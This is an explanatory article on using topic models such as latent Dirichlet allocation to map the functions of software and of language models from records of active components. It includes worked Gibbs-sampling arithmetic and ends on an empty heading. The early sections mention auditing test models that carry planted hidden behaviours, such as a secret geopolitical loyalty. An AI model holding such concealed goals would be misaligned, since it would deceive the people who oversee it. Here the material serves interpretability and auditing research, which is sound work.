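# Topic models over execution traces: what latent Dirichlet allocation can and cannot reveal about an AI system's internal functions

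## What is an auditor trying to find in a record of active components?

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of documents. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) developed it mainly for text. Given the articles of a scientific journal, it produces groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles, and a reader can usually recognise a group as genetics or evolution. Software engineers later applied the method to records of which parts of a program ran, and interpreted each recurring group of parts as one of the program's functions. An analyst can do the same with records of which components were active inside a neural network. It is much less clear whether the resulting groups would give a safety auditor a dependable map of what the system does.

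An auditor can inspect every part of the system, but nobody has a list of what the parts are for. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of test models for this kind of work, defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and an investigator has to find out which. The planted behaviours are known in advance, but an ordinary model comes with no answer key because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

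People who maintain old software face a milder version of the problem. Eisenbarth, Koschke and Simon, in *Aiding Program Comprehension by Static and Dynamic Feature Analysis*, describe the usual situation, in which the documentation is out of date, the original architects have left, and it is not obvious which of many modules implement a given function. The maintainer has one advantage over the AI auditor, which is that somebody wrote each piece of the program for a purpose, so there are functions to find. It is partly an open question whether the inside of a trained network divides into functions at all.

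### Components, traces and functional units

A component is any part of a system whose activity an analyst can record. In a program the natural choice is the method, a named block of code that other code can call. An execution trace is the record of which components were active, and how often, during one run of the program or one input to the model. (Eisenbarth and colleagues use "trace" for the full sequence of calls and "execution summary" for the bare list of what ran. The record that matters here lies between the two, since it keeps the counts and drops the order.)

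In *Correlating Features and Code by Dynamic and Semantic Analysis*, Wu (2015) logged the method calls in JHotDraw, an open-source Java drawing program with 4,710 methods, while using the Rectangle button to draw a new figure. Four variations on that task produced 7,889 recorded events. After Wu filtered out methods that appear almost anywhere, the log still had 6,657 events, and the code that draws rectangles is somewhere among them.

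A functional unit is a set of components that together do one identifiable job, such as drawing a rectangle or moving a figure. The software literature calls it a functional feature and defines it by its externally visible effects. Eisenbarth and colleagues define a feature as an observable result of value to a user. They add that their technique does not suit features visible only internally, such as a garbage collector, which frees unused memory without the user noticing. That exclusion is reasonable for someone maintaining a drawing program but awkward for an auditor, who may care most about the functions that no user sees.

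One run usually exercises several functions at once. Eisenbarth and colleagues give the example of four runs: draw a circle and move it, draw a circle and scale it, draw a rectangle and move it, draw a rectangle and scale it. None of the four isolates moving, but methods that appear in both runs with a move and in neither of the others are good candidates for the code that moves things. Methods shared only by the two circle runs are candidates for the code that draws circles. LDA does a statistical version of this, comparing many mixed records to recover the functions that make them up.

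A language model has several kinds of component that an auditor could record. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to compute a probability for each possible next token. One kind of component is the neuron, a unit inside a layer that computes a single number, its activation, for each token. Six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, contain 86,016 neurons. Unlike a software method, which either runs or does not, a neuron has a graded value, so someone has to decide how large a value counts as active.

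In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router's choices already form a discrete log, much like a log of method calls. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats each expert as a functional block, automatically generates a description of its role, and checks the description.

The remaining option is for the analyst to construct the components. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active directions in a large learned set. Each learned direction is called a latent. Latents are often easier to label than neurons, but Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, point out that SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, which is a different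 aim from capturing the model's computation.

An auditor looks for groups of components because single neurons mostly make poor units of analysis, and combinations might work better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural parts, whether neurons, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) or layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise finds that these parts often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles.

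### Traces as documents

*Applying Semantic Analysis to Feature Execution Traces* (Kuhn, Greevy and Gîrba, 2005) states the analogy behind the method, in which a trace is a document and the method calls in it are its terms. In the paper's small example, trace X calls methods a, b and c once each, and trace Y calls a twice. The resulting table has one row per trace, (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0), and the same form as a table of word counts. Kuhn, Greevy and Gîrba analysed such tables with latent semantic indexing, an older relative of LDA. Wu later used LDA and concluded that "a feature is also a latent topic".

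| In text | In a drawing program | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Word | A method call | A neuron, expert or latent active on a token |
| Document | The trace of one run | The trace of one prompt |
| Collection | All the recorded runs | All the recorded prompts |
| Topic | Hoped to be a function, such as moving a figure | Hoped to be a function, such as addition |

In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. For example, a topic for moving figures might give probability 0.2 to the method that updates a figure's position, 0.1 to the method that redraws the canvas, and almost 0 to the method that saves a file. LDA treats each trace as a mixture of topics, so the run that draws a circle and then moves it could be 60% one topic and 40% another. The same method can have a high probability under several topics.

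The analogy is mathematically legitimate. Blei and colleagues define a word only as a basic unit of discrete data, and they write that LDA is "not necessarily tied to text". But LDA ignores the order of words in a document, and therefore the order of calls in a trace, so it cannot distinguish a run that selects a figure and then deletes it from any other run with the same call counts.

The analogy with text does not guarantee that topics found in execution traces will make sense to readers. Blei and colleagues called the hidden variables "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, but made "no epistemological claims" for them beyond their use in representing probability distributions on sets of words. Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* explains that the results look like topics because of the statistical structure of language and how it interacts with LDA's assumptions. Method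 calls and neuron activations have their own statistical structure, which may not interact with those assumptions in the same way.

### The hypothesis behind the method

For the last row of the table to hold, one more thing has to be true: components that recur together serve a common function. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, build a version of this into their definition. They look for sets of neurons that are densely active together on a group of inputs sharing some topic, unknown in advance, and they take each set for a function module. (They use a clustering algorithm of their own, not LDA, and assign every neuron to exactly one module.)

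The hypothesis is plausible because code that moves a figure has to run whenever a figure moves, so the methods involved will appear together across traces. But co-activation, where two or more components are active in the same trace, has other causes. If a program stores an undo step every time the user draws something, the drawing and undo methods will appear together in every trace where the user draws, though they do different jobs. If every French prompt in a sample happens to be a recipe, neurons for French and neurons for cooking will look like one group. Two components that are active nearly all the time will also appear together in most traces, even if they are unrelated.

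Shilov and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire corrected for that last problem when they searched for recurring groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B across ten million prompts. They scored each pair of neurons by how far its co-occurrence exceeded what the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict. For each prompt, they kept only the neurons with the greatest estimated influence on the predicted token. They estimated influence by multiplying a neuron's activation by how much a small change in it would shift the token's log-probability. Their successes therefore support the claim that neurons that are *influential* together form units. LDA would normally receive a record of activity alone, which is weaker evidence.

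### Four requirements for a faithful map

Suppose an auditor runs LDA on a large set of traces and gets fifty topics. Calling the result a faithful map of the system's functional units commits the auditor to four claims:

1. Each topic matches a function.
2. The topics cover the functions.
3. The topics recur when someone repeats the analysis.
4. Intervening on a topic's components changes the function.

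*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on sentences that describe a model's internal states, counts an explanation as faithful when the role it gives a state is the role the state plays in producing the output. By that standard, a topic fails if it combines two functions, contains only part of one, or tracks what the inputs were about rather than what the system did with them. It also fails if its label is wrong, which is easy to overlook because people attach labels after seeing the topic. Wu read the words "figure change listener event remove" as a feature for drawing figures, but they could equally describe the code that notifies the rest of the program when a figure changes.

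When Yu and colleagues looked for ten modules in one model, they found a single large one for algorithmic programming. When they looked for twenty, it split into narrower ones, including code analysis and debugging. Neither result is wrong, but an auditor who accepts a match at any level of detail can match nearly anything, so the auditor has to choose the level before looking for matches.

An auditor can miss a function in two ways. The function may never run during recording, in which case no analysis of the traces will find it. Or it may run but get no topic, perhaps because it is rare or because its components also serve other functions. Wu acknowledges that the recorded scenarios do not cover all of JHotDraw. Kuhn and colleagues say the same of their own recordings, but add that locating a given feature does not require complete coverage. That is reasonable for a maintainer who already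 knows which feature to look for, but an auditor is looking for functions that nobody thought to exercise.

Coverage is hard to measure without a list of all the functions a system has. Shilov and colleagues measure the share of prompts they can explain instead. On 10.3% of prompts held back from the search, they found a small group of neurons that accounts for the contribution of at least one layer to the prediction, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This share of prompts can differ widely from the share of functions found. Among the groups they classified, grammar made up 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explained. They also warn that failing to find a group does not show that none exists. With planted behaviours, like those in *AuditBench*, an auditor can calculate the share found, but only of the behaviours that were planted.

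An auditor can repeat the analysis on the same traces with a different random start, on fresh traces from the same system, or with a different number of topics. A topic fails the test if it disappears, or if its high-probability components change so much that the auditor would have given it another name. Some change is inevitable when the number of topics changes, as the programming module shows, so the first two repetitions are more informative. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) rightly treats stability separately from faithfulness, because a flaw in the recording will produce the same wrong topic every time.

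The fourth requirement can't be checked from the traces alone. The auditor has to ablate components, which means switching them off or fixing their values, and see what changes in the output. If a topic corresponds to the part that does a job, ablating its main components should damage that job, leave unrelated jobs mostly intact, and do more harm than ablating the same number of components at random. A topic that misses any of these fails the requirement. Yu and colleagues did not test their modules this way. They showed that a simple classifier, given only the average activity of each of ten modules in a 7-billion-parameter model, could name the category of an input about 75% of the time. This shows that the modules carry information about the kind of task, but not that the model relies on them to do it.

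Shilov and colleagues ran the test, and one of their groups passed. Its six neurons, each in a different layer, make words that start with a vowel more likely after the article "an". The researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When the researchers instead kept only the six neurons in those layers, plus four that are active on a large share of prompts, and removed the rest, the median was 0.053. This suggests that the six neurons are necessary for the behaviour and, within those layers, close to sufficient.

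On a sample of 100 prompts, only the group and the four common neurons were left running in those layers. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others compensated. An auditor who tested a topic one component at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered.

The choice of test can also change the verdict in other ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria rank the same explanations differently, and breaks each criterion down into which comparisons it makes, how it scores them, and how it combines the scores. Most criteria report a mean, but others report the correlation between predicted and observed responses, which can be high even when every prediction is too large by the same factor. An auditor who reports that a topic passed an intervention test therefore needs to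 say which components were turned off, on which inputs, and how large a change in which output counted as a pass. The auditor should preferably decide all of this before seeing the results.

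## How does latent Dirichlet allocation find topics in a table of counts?

LDA combines a model of how topics could produce a table of counts with a procedure for inferring the topics from an actual table. The table below, which is small enough to follow by hand, shows five traces of an imaginary system with six components. Components a1 and a2 carry out function A, b1 and b2 carry out function B, both functions use s, and u is active whatever the system does.

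| Trace | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| T2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| T3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| T4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| T5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Traces T1 and T2 exercise function A, T3 and T4 exercise function B, and T5 exercises both. LDA receives only the counts, with no information about the functions. An occurrence is one activation of one component. Each trace contains ten occurrences, so the table holds 50 in total.

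### The model

The model is a random procedure that could have produced the table. Nobody supposes that programs run this way, or that people write this way. Griffiths and Steyvers, in *Finding scientific topics*, describe it as reducing the complex process of writing a paper to a few simple probabilistic steps. The analyst fixes the number of topics, K, in advance. Each topic k has its own distribution over components, $\varphi_k$. The procedure for each trace d is then:

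1. Draw the trace's topic proportions, $\theta_d$, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. These are K numbers that sum to one, such as 0.7 and 0.3.
2. For each occurrence, draw a topic z, where topic k has probability $\theta_{dk}$.
3. Draw a component w from that topic's distribution $\varphi_k$.

Blei and colleagues also draw each document's length at random, but nothing else in the model depends on it. Step 2 draws a topic separately for each occurrence, so one trace can mix several topics. An ordinary clustering model would draw only one topic per trace, so it would have to put T5 in A, in B or in a cluster of its own.

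A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. With a single parameter α, its density is proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha-1}$, where $\theta_k$ is the proportion of topic $k$. If α is 1, every set of proportions is equally likely. Values below 1 make mixtures dominated by a few topics more likely, and values above 1 make even mixtures more likely.

In the basic version of the model, the topics are fixed unknown quantities. Blei and colleagues also give an extended version, which draws each $\varphi_k$ from a second Dirichlet distribution, so that a component missing from the training data does not get probability zero. Here β is the parameter of that second distribution, but its meaning varies between papers. *PRISM-GEP*, a paper on gene-expression data, points out that β stands for the topics' distributions in the original formulation and for the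 Dirichlet parameter in most software based on Gibbs sampling.

Multiplying the steps together gives the joint probability of everything in the model, both the observed components w and the hidden z, θ and φ:

$$P(w,z,\theta,\varphi)=\prod_{k}\mathrm{Dir}(\varphi_k;\beta)\;\prod_{d}\Big[\mathrm{Dir}(\theta_d;\alpha)\prod_{n}\theta_{d,z_{dn}}\,\varphi_{z_{dn},w_{dn}}\Big]$$

The last product has two factors for each occurrence n in trace d, the probability of its topic and the probability of its component given that topic.

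### Why nobody computes the exact answer

An analyst wants the posterior distribution, meaning the probability of the hidden quantities given the table. For the topic assignments it is

$$P(z\mid w)=\frac{P(w,z)}{\sum_{z'}P(w,z')}$$

The numerator is easy to compute, but the denominator adds up one term for every way of assigning occurrences to topics, and n occurrences can be assigned to K topics in $K^n$ ways. For the five traces, that is $2^{50}$ assignments, about a million billion. Griffiths and Steyvers analysed 28,154 journal abstracts containing 3,026,970 word occurrences. With 300 topics, the number of assignments has about 7.5 million digits.

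The sum is hard to compute because it is long and doesn't split into independent pieces. The topic assigned to one occurrence depends on the topics assigned to the others in the same trace and, because all traces share the same topics, to those in every other trace.

*E-LDA* (2025) summarises known results showing that inferring the full posterior is NP-hard even with two topics, so no efficient general solution is known. Under extra assumptions, efficient algorithms can approximate the topics. Sontag and Roy, in *Complexity of Inference in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, proved that even when the topics are known, finding the most probable topic assignment for a single document is NP-hard if the document may use many topics.

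They also proved that an exact search is manageable when a document uses few topics. For a document of N words that uses at most τ of the K topics, the search takes time proportional to $(NK)^{\tau}(N+\tau)^3$. A program run that exercises two or three functions might use few enough topics, but a long prompt to a language model might not. In either case, the algorithms people use in practice are not guaranteed to find the best answer.

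### Collapsed Gibbs sampling

Griffiths and Steyvers avoid the sum by sampling. Their algorithm starts from a random assignment of occurrences to topics, then goes through the occurrences one at a time and redraws each one's topic, given the current topics of all the others. After enough passes, it visits assignments roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. This is Gibbs sampling, and it is "collapsed" because integrating out θ and φ beforehand means the sampler never has to track them.

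Integrating over all possible values of θ and φ leaves an expression in counts:

$$P(z)=\prod_d\frac{\Gamma(K\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha)^K}\,\frac{\prod_k\Gamma(n_{dk}+\alpha)}{\Gamma(n_d+K\alpha)}$$

$$P(w\mid z)=\prod_k\frac{\Gamma(V\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)^V}\,\frac{\prod_w\Gamma(n_{kw}+\beta)}{\Gamma(n_k+V\beta)}$$

Here $n_{dk}$ is the number of occurrences in trace d assigned to topic k, $n_{kw}$ is the number of times component w is assigned to topic k across all traces, $n_k$ and $n_d$ are the totals for the topic and the trace, and V is the number of different components. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The derivation uses only one of its properties, $\Gamma(x+1)=x\,\Gamma(x)$.

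Take one occurrence of component w in trace d and remove it from all the counts. Putting it back in topic k has these effects:

- $n_{dk}$ rises by one, which multiplies P(z) by $n_{dk}+\alpha$.
- $n_{kw}$ rises by one, which multiplies P(w | z) by $n_{kw}+\beta$.
- $n_k$ rises by one, which divides P(w | z) by $n_k+V\beta$.
- $n_d$ rises by one, which divides P(z) by $n_d+K\alpha$. This is the same for every topic, so it has no effect on the choice.

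The probability of topic k for this occurrence is therefore

$$P(z=k\mid\text{everything else})\;\propto\;(n_{dk}+\alpha)\,\frac{n_{kw}+\beta}{n_k+V\beta}$$

with all counts taken after the removal. The first factor is large if the topic is already common in this trace. The fraction is large if the topic already accounts for many occurrences of this component and not too much else. Components that keep turning up in the same traces therefore pull one another into the same topic. Griffiths and Steyvers describe the favoured assignments as a compromise between having few topics per document and few words per topic, with α and β setting the terms.

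After enough passes through the data, the analyst throws away the early ones, which still reflect the random start, and converts the counts of a later one into estimates:

$$\hat\varphi_{kw}=\frac{n_{kw}+\beta}{n_k+V\beta}\qquad\qquad\hat\theta_{dk}=\frac{n_{dk}+\alpha}{n_d+K\alpha}$$

### One update by hand, and the output

For the five traces, V = 6, and we set K = 2 and α = β = 0.1. Suppose that, early in a run, seven of T1's ten occurrences are in topic 1 and three are in topic 2. Across all traces, a1 has four occurrences in topic 1 and two in topic 2, and each topic holds 25 occurrences in total. The sampler now reaches an a1 in T1 that is in topic 2. Removing it from the counts leaves topic 2 with two occurrences from T1, one occurrence of a1 across all traces, and 24 occurrences in total.

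| | Trace factor | Component factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 7 + 0.1 = 7.1 | (4 + 0.1) / (25 + 0.6) = 0.160 | 1.137 |
| Topic 2 | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 | (1 + 0.1) / (24 + 0.6) = 0.045 | 0.094 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 1.231, gives topic 1 a probability of 92% and topic 2 a probability of 8%. The sampler picks a topic at random using those probabilities. If it picks topic 1, a1 then has five occurrences in topic 1 and one in topic 2, which makes the next a1 more likely to be assigned to topic 1.

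By contrast, if u has ten occurrences in each topic, the component factors for an occurrence of u in the same trace are nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.37, so the topic probabilities depend almost entirely on the trace factor. Topic 1 gets 78% because most of the other occurrences in T1 are assigned to it.

After many passes the sampler sorts the a's from the b's. In one typical assignment, T1 and T2 belong entirely to topic 1 and T3 and T4 entirely to topic 2. In T5, a1 and a2 go to topic 1, b1 and b2 go to topic 2, and the topics share s and u equally. The estimated topics are then:

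| | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.121 | 0.395 |
| Topic 2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.121 | 0.395 |

The estimated proportions are:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Topic 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

These two tables are the whole output. Without any labels, the method has separated the components specific to A from those specific to B and represented T5 as a mixture. It has also put s in both topics and made u the most probable component of each, which matters if the topics are read as functions.

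The even split of T5 is less certain than it looks in the table. Assigning both of T5's s occurrences and all four of its u occurrences to topic 1 divides the trace 8 to 2, and this assignment is about 13 times as probable as the balanced one above. The mirror-image assignment, which divides the trace 2 to 8, is equally probable. Averaged over many samples, T5 comes out half and half, but an analyst who looks at one sample may well conclude that the trace is 80% function A. Averaging is also complicated by the arbitrary numbering of topics, because topic 1 in one sample may be topic 2 in another.

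Published tests on artificial data gave similarly good results. In the tutorial *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths built 16 short documents from two topics that share the word "bank". One topic gave "money", "loan" and "bank" a probability of one third each, and after 64 passes the sampler estimated 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39. In *Finding scientific topics*, they generated 2,000 images of 25 pixels from ten topics, each a horizontal or vertical bar, and all three algorithms they tried recovered the bars.

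But both tests used data generated by LDA's own procedure, so they show only that the algorithm can find topics when topics did generate the counts. On the real abstracts, most of the topics Griffiths and Steyvers examined matched research areas, but one consisted of general scientific vocabulary. They explain that some topics contain words that occur together for other reasons, such as being used to describe data or express tentative conclusions.

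### What α, β and K do

Both Dirichlet parameters act like imaginary occurrences added to the real counts. Each trace starts with α occurrences of every topic, and each topic starts with β occurrences of every component. The larger these parameters are, the more data it takes to move an estimate away from an even spread.

Steyvers and Griffiths report that α = 50/K and β = 0.01 work well for many text collections. With K = 2, α would be 25, which would add 50 imaginary occurrences to the ten real ones in each trace. Even if all ten of T1's occurrences were in topic 1, its estimated share would be 58% instead of 99%. The rule suits long documents and many topics, but it is a poor choice for short traces.

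Smaller changes in α can also affect which assignment is more probable. Suppose T1 and T2 belong to topic 1, T3 and T4 belong to topic 2, and only the a1 and a2 occurrences in T5 belong to topic 1. Moving the s and u occurrences of T1 and T2 into topic 2 leaves only a1 and a2 in topic 1. With α = 0.1, this move makes the assignment 27 times less probable, but with α = 0.5, it makes it about twice as probable. The move shortens topic 1's list of components but splits T1 and T2 between topics, and a smaller α penalizes that splitting more heavily. The same five traces can therefore support two different descriptions of topic 1, depending on a setting that many analysts leave at its default.

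Analysts can estimate α from the data instead of choosing it. Sontag and Roy estimated a separate α for each of 200 topics in a collection of machine-learning abstracts. The values ranged from 0.0009 to 0.135, with a median of 0.01. In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach, Mimno and McCallum recommend unequal values of α, so that some topics can be more common than others in every document, and a single β for all words. In their tests, models with these settings assigned higher probability to unseen documents, and the results were less sensitive to the number of topics.

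β controls how finely the method divides the material. According to Griffiths and Steyvers, a large β would divide scientific papers into a few topics at the level of whole disciplines, and a small one into many specific areas of research. For traces, the same setting could decide whether "drawing" is one topic or whether circles and rectangles get their own.

K has a similar effect and is harder to ignore, because the analyst has to choose its value. Steyvers and Griffiths warn that too few topics will be very broad and too many will pick out idiosyncratic combinations of words. For the abstracts, Griffiths and Steyvers estimated how probable the whole collection was under eight values of K from 50 to 1,000, and found a peak at 300. They note that the best value depends on α and β and on choices such as which common words to delete. This value is the number of topics that best accounts for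 the counts, which may differ from the number of functions in the system.

Default LDA settings borrowed from text analysis have given poor results in software engineering. In *Configuring Topic Models for Software Engineering Tasks in TraceLab*, Dit, Panichella and colleagues used LDA to match 30 written use cases of a medical-office program to the 47 classes of code that implement them. They applied it to the text of the use cases and the code, not to execution traces. With settings taken from an earlier study, 20% of the proposed links were correct by the time the method had found 6% of the true links. With settings chosen by an automatic search, about 80% were still correct when it had found 20% of the true links.

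The search scores each setting by how compact and well separated the resulting groups of documents are. An auditor can therefore use it without a list of the system's functions. However, compact, well-separated groups are not necessarily correct, and a system whose functions overlap heavily may not have such groups.

### Variational inference

The main alternative to Gibbs sampling approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to match it as closely as possible. Blei and colleagues used this approach when they introduced LDA. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization Algorithms Generally Improve Topic Model Fits* (Carbonetto, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that it is still more widely used than Gibbs sampling.

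The simpler distribution treats θ and the topic of each occurrence as independent of one another. Each trace gets its own Dirichlet parameters $\gamma_k$, and each occurrence n gets its own probabilities $q_{nk}$ of belonging to each topic. Fitting means minimising the KL divergence between the simple distribution and the true posterior, which comes down to alternating two updates:

$$q_{nk}\;\propto\;\varphi_{k,w_n}\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}[\log\theta_k]\big)\qquad\qquad\gamma_k=\alpha+\sum_n q_{nk}$$

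The left-hand update resembles the Gibbs rule because it multiplies how well the component suits the topic by how common the topic is in the trace. But this method divides each occurrence into fractions across all the topics, whereas Gibbs sampling assigns it to one topic at random. An outer loop then re-estimates the topics from the fractions. The computation for a document of $N$ words grows roughly as $N^2K$.

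*Hybrid Variational/Gibbs Collapsed Inference in Topic Models* (Welling, Teh and Kappen, 2012) compares collapsed Gibbs sampling with variational inference. Collapsed Gibbs sampling is unbiased, but it is slow when counts are large and needs many samples to average out the noise. Variational inference is fast and accurate for large counts but biased for small ones. This bias could matter in an audit, because the component of interest may be rarely used and so have small counts.

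The choice of algorithm seems to matter less in practice than the settings. In *On Smoothing and Inference for Topic Models*, Asuncion, Welling and Smyth (2012) found that the algorithms differ mainly in how much they smooth the counts, and that tuning the Dirichlet parameters considerably narrows the gaps in performance. An auditor should probably work on α, β and K before comparing algorithms.

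### What the model leaves out

Whichever algorithm an analyst uses, it works from the table of counts. Besides the order of events, the table omits:

- When each component was active, and for how long.
- How strongly it was active, unless someone converts strength into a count.
- The wiring, meaning which component called another or passed a signal to it.

Ignoring word order loses information even in ordinary text. In an example from Blei and colleagues, a news article about the William Randolph Hearst Foundation, their model could assign the words of the foundation's name to several topics, although the name is obviously a unit. Ignoring which functions call which may lose more in an execution trace. If a1 always calls a2, anyone with access to the code can see it, but LDA has to infer a connection from their high counts in both T1 and T2.

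The model also takes K as known and treats the occurrences in a trace as exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Exchangeable occurrences can still depend on one another. Seeing a1 early in a trace makes a2 more likely later, because it suggests the trace contains a lot of topic 1. But once the topic proportions and the topics themselves are fixed, each occurrence is drawn independently.

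Program runs violate this assumption. A loop may call one method a thousand times because the user opened a large file. LDA treats those calls as a thousand separate pieces of evidence about the trace's topics, although they all came from running one loop. LDA also cannot represent a requirement that a1 and a2 both run for function A to work. Under topic 1, a trace with five occurrences of a1 and none of a2 is only less likely than one with an even split.

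### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) offers another way to describe what LDA does with the table, without starting from probability. NMF approximates a table X by the product of two smaller tables, W and H, where none of the three has negative entries. For the five traces, X has six rows, one per component, and five columns, one per trace. W has a column of six numbers for each topic, and H has a column of two numbers for each trace.

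Multiplying LDA's estimated topics by its estimated topic proportions and by the ten occurrences per trace gives an expected count for every cell in the table. For trace T1, the expected counts are about 2.4, 2.4, 0.1, 0.1, 1.2 and 3.9, and the actual counts are 3, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 4. For trace T5, the expected counts are about 1.2 for each of the first five components and 3.9 for u, and the actual counts are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4.

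Geiger and Park (2024), in *On the Connection Between Non-negative Matrix Factorization and Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, work out exactly how close the methods are. They start from the version of NMF that minimises a generalised KL divergence between the table and its approximation:

$$D(X\,\|\,WH)=\sum_{v,d}\Big(x_{vd}\log\frac{x_{vd}}{(WH)_{vd}}-x_{vd}+(WH)_{vd}\Big)$$

The scale of the solution is arbitrary, because doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H leaves their product unchanged. Requiring every column of both tables to sum to one fixes the scale and gives probabilistic latent semantic analysis, a predecessor of LDA. Adding a Dirichlet prior on the topic proportions then gives the basic form of LDA. Geiger and Park prove that the factorization with these additions has the same objective and the same standard variational algorithm as LDA.

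The prior is therefore the only difference between LDA and its predecessor. Without it, each document has its own free proportions, so the number of parameters grows with the collection. Blei and colleagues found that the older method overfitted badly as a result, and that it had no natural way to assign a probability to a new document.

Carbonetto and colleagues connect NMF and topic models through the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events. If each count follows this distribution, the likelihood under NMF equals the likelihood under a topic model without priors, multiplied by a term that depends only on the length of each trace. Maximising one therefore maximises the other, after rescaling. They found that fast algorithms developed for NMF often fit topic models better and in less time than the usual algorithms, which can stall far from a good solution. Researchers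 have already used this approach on genetic data with more than 100,000 rows and columns, so using it on a large table of neurons and prompts may be feasible.

Because no entry in W or H is negative, a topic in the factorization can only add activity. Suppose that running function B switches off a component that would otherwise be active. Neither method can record this suppression as a negative number, so at best an analyst will see a topic without that component.

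Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, extend topic models to neural networks. They replace LDA's discrete words with small vectors, each a direction multiplied by a strength, that add up to the network's internal representation of an input. In the limit of many tiny contributions, finding the most probable explanation of a representation becomes the same problem as training a standard kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE). They conclude that an SAE's latents are better understood as themes in the data than as mechanisms someone can steer. The derivation supports only Shilov and colleagues' narrower point that reconstructing activations is a different goal from capturing the model's computation. LDA has the same limitation, since it is fitted only to describe a table of counts.

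## How has the method been used on the execution traces of ordinary software?

Software engineers were sorting the code in execution traces by function before anyone used LDA to do it. In *Locating features in source code*, Eisenbarth, Koschke and Simon (2003) reconstruct the mapping between a program's features and its code, allowing one unit of code to contribute to several features. Their technique uses concept analysis, which starts from a table showing only whether each component ran in each trace. A concept is a set of components and a set of traces in which every component ran in every trace, and neither set can be enlarged without breaking that rule.

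The five traces in the worked example above contain four concepts:

- s and u, in all five traces
- a1, a2, s and u, in T1, T2 and T5
- b1, b2, s and u, in T3, T4 and T5
- all six components, in T5

Concept analysis therefore identifies s and u as shared components, whereas LDA put them in both topics. But concept analysis is sensitive to noise because it treats one call the same as a hundred. A stray call to a1 in T3 would increase the number of concepts from four to six, while LDA would treat the call as a slightly unlikely event.

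The concepts also depend on how programmers organised the code. As Eisenbarth and colleagues explain, if a drawing program has one method for moving every kind of figure, the analysis gives one concept for moving. If circles, rectangles and lines each have their own method, it gives separate concepts for moving circles and moving rectangles.

Kuhn and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no table with counts and used latent semantic indexing, which approximates the table with a simpler one and uses that to measure how similar the traces are. They tried it on two programs. For Ejp-presenter, a viewer for execution traces, they recorded 13 tests, assuming that each exercised a different feature. The traces fell into six clusters, and some of the groupings make sense, such as the file chooser with the colour chooser.

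The second program was SmallWiki, which lets users create and edit web pages. All six of its recorded features fell into a single cluster. SmallWiki has a very generic structure, so different features call much the same methods and differ mainly in the parameters they pass. LDA on the same counts would face the same difficulty, because a record of which components ran does not distinguish functions that use the same components on different data.

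The idea that a topic *is* a function comes from work on source code. In *A Theory of Aspects as Latent Topics*, Baldi, Lopes and colleagues (2008) proposed that "a concern is a latent topic". A concern is something a program has to deal with, such as saving files or handling errors, and its code may be spread over many modules. Baldi and colleagues treated each source file as a document and ran LDA on the names of its classes, methods and fields, and the names of the methods it calls. The collection held 4,632 Java projects, totalling 38.7 million lines of code. Many of the 125 topics are easy to recognise, such as the one with the top words "file path directory exists dir".

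They also measured how widely each topic is scattered. If $p_j$ is the share of a topic found in file j, and there are M files, its scattering is the normalised entropy

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j$$

A topic confined to one file scores 0, and a topic spread evenly over all files scores 1. In JHotDraw, the drawing program that Wu later studied, a topic about stepping through lists scored 0.64 and one about dragging and dropping scored 0.35.

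Other researchers had already searched JHotDraw for concerns, and Baldi and colleagues matched 17 of those earlier findings to their own topics. They also named the topics themselves, partly by consulting JHotDraw's documentation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### Thirty topics from a drawing program

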